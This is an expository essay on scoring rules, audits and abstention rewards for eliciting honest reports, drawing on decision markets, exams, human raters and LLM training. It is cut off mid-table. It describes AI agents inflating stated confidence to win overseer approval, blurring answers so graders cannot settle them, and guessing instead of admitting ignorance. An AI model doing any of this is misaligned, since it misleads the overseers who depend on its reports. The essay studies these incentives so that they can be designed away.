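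Dropping cases also makes systems harder to compare. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations, because some seasons and places are easier to forecast than others. A system whose hardest claims are dropped will look better than an equally good system whose hardest claims remain. Meteorologists adjust for difficulty with skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast, but these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

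### When the report decides what the overseer sees

Researchers have worked out the theory of report-dependent settlement for decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. For example, a company might have to choose between investing in solar and wind energy. Experts take turns forecasting each option's chance of making a profit, and each expert earns a score for improving on the previous forecast. The company then picks the option that looks better and learns only how that one turns out. Hanson suggested voiding all bets on the other option, which amounts to dropping the unsettled cases.

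Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this arrangement can reward lying. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give an example in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse option, and the expert expects to earn 2/9.

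Chen and colleagues prove that a market can make truthful reporting strictly best only if the company's decision rule has full support, meaning that it chooses every option with positive probability whatever the experts say. If the company never chose wind after a certain final forecast, two experts who disagreed only about wind would expect the same payment from any given report, so no scoring rule could make each strictly prefer reporting their own belief.

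Full support is also enough if the company divides each score by the probability with which it chose the option. If the company chooses an option with probability φ and then pays *S* ÷ φ, the option contributes φ × (*S* ÷ φ) = *S* to the expert's expected payment. The expert therefore expects the same total as if the company had tried every option, even when φ depends on the forecasts. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) set out this calculation in *Securities Based Decision Markets* and show that traders in a securities market have the same expected payoff if each winning contract pays 1 ÷ φ instead of 1.

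The drawback is that the company must sometimes act against its own judgement. It can choose its favourite 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% it must build the other plant and multiply the scores by 100. If the company only wants to know which option is best, it can ask a single expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that suitable payments make the company's preferred option the most profitable one for the expert to recommend, without any randomness. However, the company does not learn the probabilities for every option.

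### Random audits

An overseer who grades claims is usually in a better position than the company, because it can check a claim without acting on it. Let the overseer pick a random fraction ε of the unsettled cases, send them to a costlier check that reveals the truth, and pay the score *S* divided by ε. The other unsettled cases pay nothing. The expected payment in an unsettled case is

ε × (*S* ÷ ε) + (1 − ε) × 0 = *S*.

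The system's expected score is therefore the same as if the overseer had checked everything, so its best report in the worked example is again 0.70. Chen and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the analogy of an overwhelmed teaching assistant who can grade only one question per exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if the assistant might pick any of them and divides each score by the chance of picking that question.

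Audits also remove the reward for strategic ambiguity, which no fixed payoff *u* above zero could do for every answer. In the last section's model, a blurred answer with a chance *p* of being right now earns *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p* = *p* on average, the same as a clear one. A small penalty for each unsettled case would then be enough to favour clear answers, but it would also apply to honest work that is hard to check.

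The disadvantage of auditing is noise. For a given score *S*, the payment has a variance of *S*²(1 ÷ ε − 1), which is 9*S*² when ε = 0.1. Since the truth is uncertain, *S* varies as well, and the total variance at ε = 0.1 is

10 × (variance of *S*) + 9 × (mean of *S*)².

The first term comes from auditing only a tenth of the cases. The second arises because the average score now arrives in rare, large amounts. The overseer can avoid most of the second term by awarding a fixed baseline *c* in every unsettled case and adding (*S* − *c*) ÷ ε after an audit. The mean is still *S*, and the variance is lowest when *c* equals the average score. The baseline must not depend on the report, or it would create a new incentive.

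The table shows the effect for an honest report of 70%, with a payment of 1 minus the Brier penalty.

| Payment for unsettled cases | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Check every case | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Audit 10%, no baseline | 0.79 | 2.44 |
| Audit 10%, baseline of 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With the baseline, the variance is ten times that of full checking, so the overseer needs ten times as many cases for an equally precise average. Because it audits only a tenth of them, it does the same number of audits as it would under full checking.

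In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would undo the weighting. If the overseer audits one answer in a group and the rest score zero, multiplying the audited score by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten. The advantage then depends only on whether the score is positive or negative, so a slightly wrong probability has the same effect on training as a badly wrong one. Leaving out the division, as Bottman and Oblomkov did in their experiments on bluffing, avoids this.

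The derivation also assumes that every audit succeeds. Suppose that, in the worked example, audits settle all the remaining false claims but only half of the remaining true ones. The best report is then 0.49 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.62, which is still below the honest report of 0.70, though closer to it than 0.54 was. Audits also cannot settle ill-posed questions, because these have no true answer.

### Confidence that earns autonomy

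Even when the truth is always revealed, a scoring rule does not guarantee honest reports if the report also affects another reward. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI agent that states its confidence before each task. The overseer lets the agent act, and the agent can earn the task reward *R*, only if that confidence reaches a threshold *t*. The agent receives a Brier score for its confidence on every task, whether or not it is allowed to act. Its total payoff gives weight *w*ᶜ to the Brier score and weight *w*ᴬ to the reward for approved tasks.

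Consider a task on which the agent's real chance of success, *p*, is below the threshold. Raising the report to *t* costs *w*ᶜ(*t* − *p*)² in calibration and gains *w*ᴬ*R*. The agent therefore scores higher by exaggerating whenever

*w*ᴬ*R* > *w*ᶜ(*t* − *p*)².

With a threshold of 0.9 and a real chance of 0.7, the right-hand side is only 0.04*w*ᶜ, so the agent will say 90% if approval is worth more than 4% of the weight on calibration.

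The trilemma in the title is that an agent cannot always choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and act without asking for permission. This follows almost directly from the setup, because if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold, an honest report will sometimes fail to win approval. With a sharp threshold, the agent can do any two of the three.

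The paper shows that the overseer should respond by setting the approval threshold above the chance of success it requires. Suppose it wants to approve tasks with at least a 70% chance of success, and approval is worth 4% of the weight on calibration to the agent. It should set the threshold at 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. Agents with a chance between 70% and 90% then all report 90%, while those below 70% report honestly and do not get approval. The overseer approves exactly the right tasks, even though many of the reports are false. This stops working once approval is worth more than 9% of the weight on calibration, because some agents below 70% then do better by claiming 100%. It also requires approval to be worth the same on every task.

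Detecting the exaggeration from outcomes takes a lot of data. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, and about 150 are enough for 20 points.

They also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, which supported all five of their hypotheses. They selected the best of several sampled responses instead of training a model, so the experiment does not show how quickly reinforcement learning would produce the same exaggeration.

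The overseer cannot use the randomisation that repairs decision markets, because it cannot rescale the agent's interest in approval as it could a payment. One alternative is for a separate critic, rewarded only by the Brier score, to state the confidence without any influence from the acting model. But the critic must know as much about the task as the acting model does, and even small errors near the threshold let some unsuitable tasks through. The paper's other remedy is to hand tasks below the threshold to a competent delegate, but this assumes that somebody can force the agent to follow the rule. A judge that escalates when its own confidence is low may face the same conflict if it is rewarded more for deciding cases itself.

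An overseer who knows the size of the outside interest can also compensate for it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony to a private banquet hall if rain is likely, and whose weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can choose a payment that, added to the forecaster's benefit from each decision, produces a proper scoring rule. If the mayor knows the benefit only roughly, the forecaster may not report truthfully, but Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will stray and how much the mayor can lose. To compensate an AI agent in this way, the overseer would have to know how much approval is worth to the agent on each task. This seems feasible when the developer sets the task rewards, and much harder when the agent has learned to pursue something else.

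### Payment without the truth

Even an expensive audit cannot settle some claims, such as a forecast for the distant future or the effect of a policy that nobody tested against an alternative. Peer prediction uses other people's reports in place of the missing truth. The simplest version pays people for agreeing with one another, but this rewards guessing what others will say. A referee who notices a subtle error in a proof, and expects the other referees to miss it, earns more by passing the proof. Prelec in 2004 and Miller and colleagues in 2005 designed early schemes with payments intended to make truthful reporting an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others tell the truth.

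Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, extend this idea to a market. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market ends with a small fixed probability, and the final forecast then stands in for the truth. If the final forecast is *f*, a person who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* earns

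*f* ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *f*) ln[(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)].

This is the logarithmic rule, averaged over the two possible truths with *f* as the probability. The last *k* people receive a flat fee instead, because too few others came after them.

The scheme works because the final forecaster has seen everyone's forecasts as well as some new information. People who report honestly expect the final forecast to match their own belief on average. Someone could still try to mislead the final forecaster, since confident agreement scores better than uncertain agreement, but the information that arrives later dilutes their influence. Srinivasan and colleagues derive a bound on this influence. If each person has a private yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, the bound guarantees that a person's influence is below one percentage point once 45 others have forecast after them. If the clues are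 right 90% of the time, 11 later forecasters are enough.

The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that participants are rational and risk-neutral, start from the same prior beliefs and know this about one another. It also assumes that different clues lead to different beliefs, that every clue carries a minimum amount of information but never comes close to settling the question, and that the clues are independent of one another given the truth. Independence is especially doubtful for a panel of LLM judges, which may have learned from much the same text and be prone to the same errors. If a persuasive but wrong argument convinces all of them, the market rewards them for agreeing with it.

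The market has other equilibria. For example, everyone could repeat the same number regardless of what they know, but they would then earn nothing, which is less than they would earn by being honest. An operator can also put *k* trusted people at the end of the market, but this brings back part of the cost of escalation. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test their market on real participants, and report mixed results from the few tests of earlier mechanisms.

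### Annulled and evenly split questions

Forecasting platforms have to close their questions even when the outcome is ambiguous. Metaculus, a site that scores people's forecasts, can annul a question, so no forecast on it counts. Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, can resolve a market 50-50, so contracts on both sides pay 50 cents.

Both practices distort the forecasts in the way the worked example predicts. The claim in that example has a 70% chance of being true. With the same chances of settlement, a contract on "true" is worth buying only below 54 cents if the market refunds all trades on unsettled claims. If unsettled claims resolve 50-50, the contract is worth 0.28 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.52, or 52 cents. Anyone who reads either price as the probability that the claim is true will underestimate it by at least 16 percentage points.

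Some traders also gain when the outcome is unclear. A trader who bought a long shot for 10 cents makes a 40-cent profit if the market resolves 50-50. A refund gives no one a profit, but it erases the loss of every trader whose bet has fallen in value since they placed it.

Polymarket used neither remedy in a well-known 2025 dispute. In a market with more than $200 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, and the market resolved to "No". Voters who end up in the minority lose a small part of their stake, so a voter who thought the outfit was a suit but expected most others to vote "No" had a financial reason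 to vote "No" as well. Traders therefore had to predict the vote as well as what Zelenskyy would wear.

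## Exams and human raters

Examiners dealt with guessing long before AI developers did, and they have tried penalties for wrong answers, credit for blank answers and marks based on stated confidence on millions of students. Exam questions seldom lack a settled answer, but exams show how people behave when right, wrong and blank answers all earn different marks. People who rate AI outputs seldom have an answer key, and they may have to enter one verdict on the rating form when several are defensible.

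### Formula scoring

The simplest way to mark a multiple-choice exam is number-right scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Students then have nothing to lose by guessing. Formula scoring, also known as negative marking, takes away 1 ÷ (*k* − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with *k* options. A blind guess is right with probability 1 ÷ *k*, so on average it earns

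(1 ÷ *k*) × 1 − [(*k* − 1) ÷ *k*] × [1 ÷ (*k* − 1)] = 0.

With five options, the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of a point. A student who can rule out one option and guesses among the other four gains an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.25, or a sixteenth of a point.

| Options ruled out (of five) | Chance of a right guess | Average points from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.06 |
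| 2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.38 |

An average gain of a sixteenth of a point per question is small for the risk involved. A student who can rule out one option on each of 40 questions and guesses on all of them gains 2.5 points on average. But about 18% of the time, the student scores lower than if they had left all 40 blank.

The general condition for when to give a clear answer implies that answering is better than leaving a blank if the chance of being right is above 1 ÷ *k*. The most likely of *k* options always has at least that chance, so a blank never raises a student's expected score. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) base their critique of formula scoring on this fact in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. Exams with formula scoring typically tell students not to guess, and obeying can only lower a student's expected score.

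Budescu and Bar-Hillel also doubt that anyone can write good instructions for students who misjudge their own uncertainty, or who want something other than the highest expected score. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and a student has exactly 50 points with one question left. This student should leave it blank even if they are 90% sure of the answer, because a wrong answer would mean failing. A student with 49 points should answer it even if they have no idea which option is right. Telling students to guess whenever they can rule out an option is usually good advice, but it doesn't help those who have mistakenly ruled out the right one.

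The penalty has no effect on the ranking if everyone answers every question. A student with *R* right answers out of *N* five-option questions then scores *R* − (*N* − *R*) ÷ 4 = 1.25*R* − 0.25*N*, which puts students in the same order as *R* does. Formula scoring therefore reduces the role of luck only if students leave blanks instead of guessing. Luck can matter a good deal, since the number of right answers among 20 blind guesses has a standard deviation of 1.8. But blanks also introduce measurement error, as Direr points out in *How to score a multiple choice test?*, because they don't distinguish a student who was torn between two options from one who had never heard of the topic.

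Budescu and Bar-Hillel favour number-right scoring. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004) later called formula scoring "irrational" in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*. The publisher of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, dropped the quarter-point penalty in 2016 after using it for decades.

### Who leaves questions blank

Many students leave blanks when guessing would raise their expected score. The forum post *Shut Up And Guess* describes one student who refused on moral grounds to guess on fifty-fifty questions, although thirty such guesses had only about a 2% chance of lowering his score. On a later exam with no penalty for wrong answers, he guessed freely and said this was different.

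Baldiga studied the same behaviour in the laboratory, using practice questions from SAT history tests. According to *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, though they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap. Test takers who skipped questions also scored significantly worse than others with the same knowledge, so skipping reflected more than a lack of knowledge.

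Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, analysed what changed when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. Women had skipped many more questions than men, and that gap shrank after the reform, which is almost automatic because without a penalty nobody has a reason to skip. But gaps in test scores narrowed too, mainly among high-performing students and in mathematics, social science and chemistry, so the old rule had taken points from some of the strongest women because they were reluctant to guess.

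Other studies suggest that the effect on scores is not always large. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, fitted a model of answering decisions to data from Turkey's university entrance exam. Women and high-ability students were significantly more risk-averse, but this had little effect on their scores, and less guessing made the scores considerably more accurate. Akyol and colleagues see this as a case for keeping the penalty. A field experiment with more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university varied which exam questions carried penalties. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk aversion changed which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

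The gap also varies by subject. Saygin and Atwater also used Turkish admissions data, and *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* reports that women skipped more questions than men in the quantitative track, but not significantly more in the others. Within that track, the gap was larger in mathematics and on harder questions, and reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk can't fully explain a gap that reverses with the subject, so students' beliefs about what they are good at probably matter too.

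Practice may narrow the gender gap in skipped questions. Candidates train intensively for Spain's national exam for junior doctors, and although women still skip more questions than men, the difference is much smaller than in most earlier research.

### Credit for blanks and for stated confidence

An examiner can give fixed credit for a blank or an explicit "I don't know" instead of subtracting points for a wrong answer. With five options and a credit of 0.2, this is equivalent to formula scoring. Adding a quarter of a point to each question's formula score and dividing by 1.25 turns the payoffs of 1, 0 and −0.25 for right, blank and wrong into 1, 0.2 and 0. A student who maximises expected score would make the same choices under both rules.

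Real students' willingness to guess may depend on how a scoring rule is framed. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments in which people imagined taking a test and stated how certain they would have to be before answering a question. As the theory predicts, the framing of the scoring rule changed how willing they were to guess.

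However, presenting the payoff as a reward does not remove the gender gap. In a mathematics contest for school students, blanks earned credit in one part and nothing in another. Even without the credit, female participants left 0.17 standard deviations more questions blank than male participants, and the credit widened the gap by another 0.14. As a result, they ranked about ten places lower.

An examiner can also let students show partial knowledge. In elimination testing, students mark the options they believe are wrong, and receive some credit even if they cannot narrow the choice to one. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compares elimination testing with negative marking. With elimination testing, the share of students who left at least one question blank fell by 28.3% on average, and the share of questions left blank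 fell by 5.3%. Average grades did not rise. A partial answer gives the examiner more information than a blank, because it distinguishes a student who has narrowed the choice to two options from one who has no idea.

In confidence-based marking, students report how sure they are of their answers. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed the best-known version for medical students. The student answers every question and rates their certainty in each answer at one of three levels.

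| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | above 80% |

The marks determine the boundaries between levels. A student with probability *p* of being right expects *p* marks at level 1, 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 at level 2, and 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6 at level 3. Level 1 therefore gives the highest expected mark when *p* is below two thirds, level 2 when it is between two thirds and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. A student who is 70% sure expects 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 marks at the three levels, so bluffing at level 3 loses half a mark on average compared with choosing level 2. Students need not leave blanks, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks.

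This is a proper scoring rule with only three possible reports. It cannot distinguish a student who is 82% sure from one who is 99% sure, but it is much easier to use in an exam than a scale of exact probabilities. Gardner-Medwin reported that medical students who had practised with the scheme used it well, and that their accuracy at each level generally fell in the intended range. That shows only loose calibration, since the top range runs from 80% to 100%. It is also weak evidence about students who first use the scheme in an exam that counts.

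Some courses go further and ask for a probability for every option. Bickel (2010), in *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education*, describes such exams in programmes that teach decision analysis, where students learn to state probabilities as part of the subject. Decades earlier, Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out how students should answer under six scoring procedures, as part of a research programme applying decision theory to tests.

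Asking test-takers how confident they are can also change which group scores higher. Petrova (2026), in *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests*, reports on research in which women scored higher than men when participants could spread their answers over several options according to how sure they were, with money at stake. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites an earlier comparison in which male students did better on SAT questions without a penalty, while a version that also scored confidence showed no significant difference. A single forced answer evidently leaves out some of what students know, and the amount varies between students.

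### Raters who must pick one verdict

People who grade AI outputs often have to give a single answer too. A rater may have to label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic" when the instructions support either reading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from missing evidence, because the rater may know everything about the comment and still find both labels reasonable. Escalating to a more expert rater helps only if that person has the authority to decide what "toxic" means.

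When raters must pick one label, their choices don't show whether they found both defensible. Suppose 60% of raters label a comment "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". The two groups may each think the other is wrong, or every rater may find both labels defensible and 60% happen to pick "toxic". Collecting more forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, because both produce the same data. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no mistakes, forced choices identify the ratings people consider defensible only if the task is fully specified, meaning that each option on the form can stand for only one opinion. One way to achieve this in a yes-or-no task is to add an option for "both are reasonable".

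Their alternative is to ask each rater for a response set, meaning every rating the rater considers reasonable. The developer then records the share of raters who included each option. In the example, genuine disagreement gives 60% for "toxic" and 40% for "not toxic", while shared indeterminacy gives 100% for both.

The difference matters when a developer uses human ratings to choose an LLM judge. Suppose humans rate 100 comments, of which 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, the humans always call those 40 "not toxic". Judge A agrees with the humans on which comments are clear and how to label them, but calls the other 40 "toxic" when forced to choose. Judge B calls those 40 "not toxic", as the humans do, but gets 20 of the clear comments wrong.

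| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments rated correctly | 60 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Close calls matching the humans' choice | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 60% | 80% |
| Verdicts that the humans find reasonable | 100% | 80% |

The usual validation method, which counts agreement with forced choices, selects judge B. If the developer asked for response sets, judge A would win.

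Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 real rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The loss should be smaller for a developer whose raters and models resolve close calls in the same way.

An earlier version of the study includes a case study on toxic comments, which shows that the ranking can depend on information nobody collected. The data came from Civil Comments, a public collection of rated online comments. The recoverable ratings merge "not toxic" with "hard to say", so raters who abstained counted as having judged the comment not toxic. Guerdan and colleagues did not know how many raters in the merged group would also have accepted "toxic", so they tried several values. They then compared five language models by how often each model's decisions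 to allow or suppress a comment matched the decisions implied by the human response sets.

If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge, matching on 61% of its decisions, while Mistral Small matched on only 6%. If 40% would have accepted it, Sonnet 3.5 matched on 42% and Mistral Small on all of them. A developer who chose the judge by agreement with the forced choices would have picked Sonnet 3.5 in either case. Mistral Small's swing from 6% to 100% suggests that it flagged nearly everything, which is hardly evidence of good judgement. But the developer could not have told from the forced-choice data whether such a judge was the worst choice or the best.

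In simulations, the wording of the rating form also affected how many ratings were needed to validate a judge. One rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item on an underspecified one. Random mistakes by raters often left the ranking of candidate judges unchanged because they made all the candidates look worse together. Habits in deciding close calls did more damage when humans and models had different ones.

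Response sets also have a weakness as a source of rewards. Two ticks, like a tie from an LLM judge, may mean that both labels are reasonable or that the rater cannot tell which is right. A tired rater can also tick everything just to finish. If a graded system gets full credit whenever its answer falls in the set, these ticks raise its unsettled payoff to 1. A separate box for "I cannot tell" would let raters distinguish uncertainty from a judgment that both labels are reasonable.

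### What carries over to models

Forced choices create the same problem when the graded system is a model, because the overseer's verdicts don't show which cases the evidence left unsettled. If raters approve 70% of the answers they cannot decide about, the unsettled payoff is in effect 0.7, although nobody chose that number. A model trained on their verdicts can then gain by making an answer too unclear to judge whenever it is less than 70% likely to win approval on its merits. A reward model trained on forced comparisons will also learn to treat whatever raters use to decide close calls, such as length or a confident tone, as part of quality.

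The arithmetic of formula scoring carries over too, and so does the problem of the pass mark. A developer who samples many answers and keeps only the highest-scoring one favours risky answers, because the low-scoring ones are discarded. The penalty for a wrong answer then has much less effect.

Because people dislike losses, they may respond differently to a penalty for errors than to an equivalent credit for "I don't know". The two have the same effect on a model trained with GRPO, as long as the model does not see a description of the rule, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and so adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing. Students also usually skip questions selectively, so their behaviour is a poor guide to a collapse into "I don't know" like the one in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs.

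A model that only reads the scoring rule in its prompt might behave more like a student, because it has learned from much human writing about exams and risk. The studies of students cannot show whether it does, so a developer would have to test this by giving the model equivalent rules in different wordings.

Training can also make a model appear to have an attitude to risk that it doesn't have. Suppose a GRPO group of *n* answers contains one guess, and the rest are "I don't know", which scores 0. As with a single audited answer, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the guess's score. The guess has an advantage of +√(*n* − 1) if it is right and −√(*n* − 1) if it is wrong. On average, training therefore encourages the guess exactly when it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever the size of the penalty for being wrong.

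With the quarter-point penalty, this training discourages a guess that is 40% likely to be right, even though it earns 0.25 points on average. With a penalty of 3 points, training encourages a guess that is 60% likely to be right, even though it loses 0.6 points on average. The model can look timid in the first case and reckless in the second. The size of the penalty starts to matter again as guesses become more common in the group.

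## Partial credit for admitted ignorance and incomplete work

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Developers who want models to admit ignorance can score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer. They can also give credit for work that is incomplete or fails its final check, such as a program that passes only some of its tests. Both kinds of partial credit are simple to calculate, but models trained with them often behave in ways the calculation does not predict.

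### Confidence targets

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives the best-known argument for crediting "I don't know". A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. Some hallucinations are hard to avoid in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

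Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but accuracy is a poor measure of whether it has. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

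Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 70%, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At 75%, answering and saying "I don't know" earn the same. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold.

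This is Chow's rule again, except that the model is shown the rule before it answers. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

They tested four models current in late 2025, with and without a simple consistency check. The check has the model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The net score in the table subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

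| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Same, with check | Net score, rule stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who states the penalty would adopt the check for all four models, whereas one who looks only at accuracy would reject it every time. Even without the check, stating the rule raised Grok 4's net score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. In a small additional test, describing the rule as a penalty instead of a credit gave similar results, so there was no sign of the framing effects that psychologists find in students.

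The models still did not abstain often enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

Credit for admitted ignorance can also remove the reward for strategic ambiguity. In the simple model of blurring, where an unclear answer hides right and wrong equally well, a blurred answer scores a weighted average of *p*, its chance of being right, and *u*, the unsettled payoff. That average can't exceed the larger of the two. If "I don't know" scores at least *u*, then either it or a clear answer always does at least as well as blurring. An overseer who cannot reduce *u* to zero can therefore raise the credit for "I don't know" instead, though this leads to more abstentions.

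### A reward of +1, 0 and −1

Kalai and colleagues changed only the prompts, not the models. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule as a training reward, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so the threshold is 50% for every question, whether about film trivia or drug doses.

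They compared this ternary reward with a binary one that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
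| No documents, ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents, ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward removed abstention almost completely, as the argument about guessing predicts. With retrieved documents, the ternary reward produced 7.8 points fewer right answers than the binary reward, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. The ternary reward is therefore better whenever a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

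Several later methods vary the credit for abstaining from question to question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates difficulty from the model's own attempts. It adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention in a GRPO group, where *p̂* is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. The adjustment ranges from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds.

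A fixed reward of 0 for abstaining already makes abstention better on hard questions and worse on easy ones, because the value of answering changes with *p*. Pan and colleagues present their adjustment as a correction to a reward that treats all questions as equally difficult, but the adjustment is zero at *p̂* = 0.5, so it strengthens the existing incentive on both sides of the old threshold without moving the threshold. The measured gains are also small. The method scored higher on abstention than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the plain reward. Each result comes from a single training run, and the evaluation used a type of LLM judge that human annotators had found to be right 82.3% of the time.

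### The abstention reward as a switch

The natural way to make a model more or less cautious is to change the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" *a*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (*a* + 1) ÷ 2. Raising *a* from −1 to −0.9 should therefore eliminate only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right, and raising it further should gradually reduce coverage, the share of questions answered.

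Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a quite different result in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each of five rewards for abstaining, from −1 to 0, on three sets of factual questions. At −1 the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9 coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases in the reward had little effect or raised coverage instead of lowering it.

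Their main experiments extended the range to +0.5. Between −0.5 and +0.5, the theoretical threshold rises from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 73.9% of questions at −0.5 and 72.7% at +0.5. In the ninth combination, coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% as the reward for abstaining increased.

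GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. The table gives the advantage of a single abstention in a group of five answers, the group size in these experiments.

| Other four answers | *a* = −1 | *a* = −0.9 | *a* = −0.5 | *a* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| One right, three wrong | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 |
| All right | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

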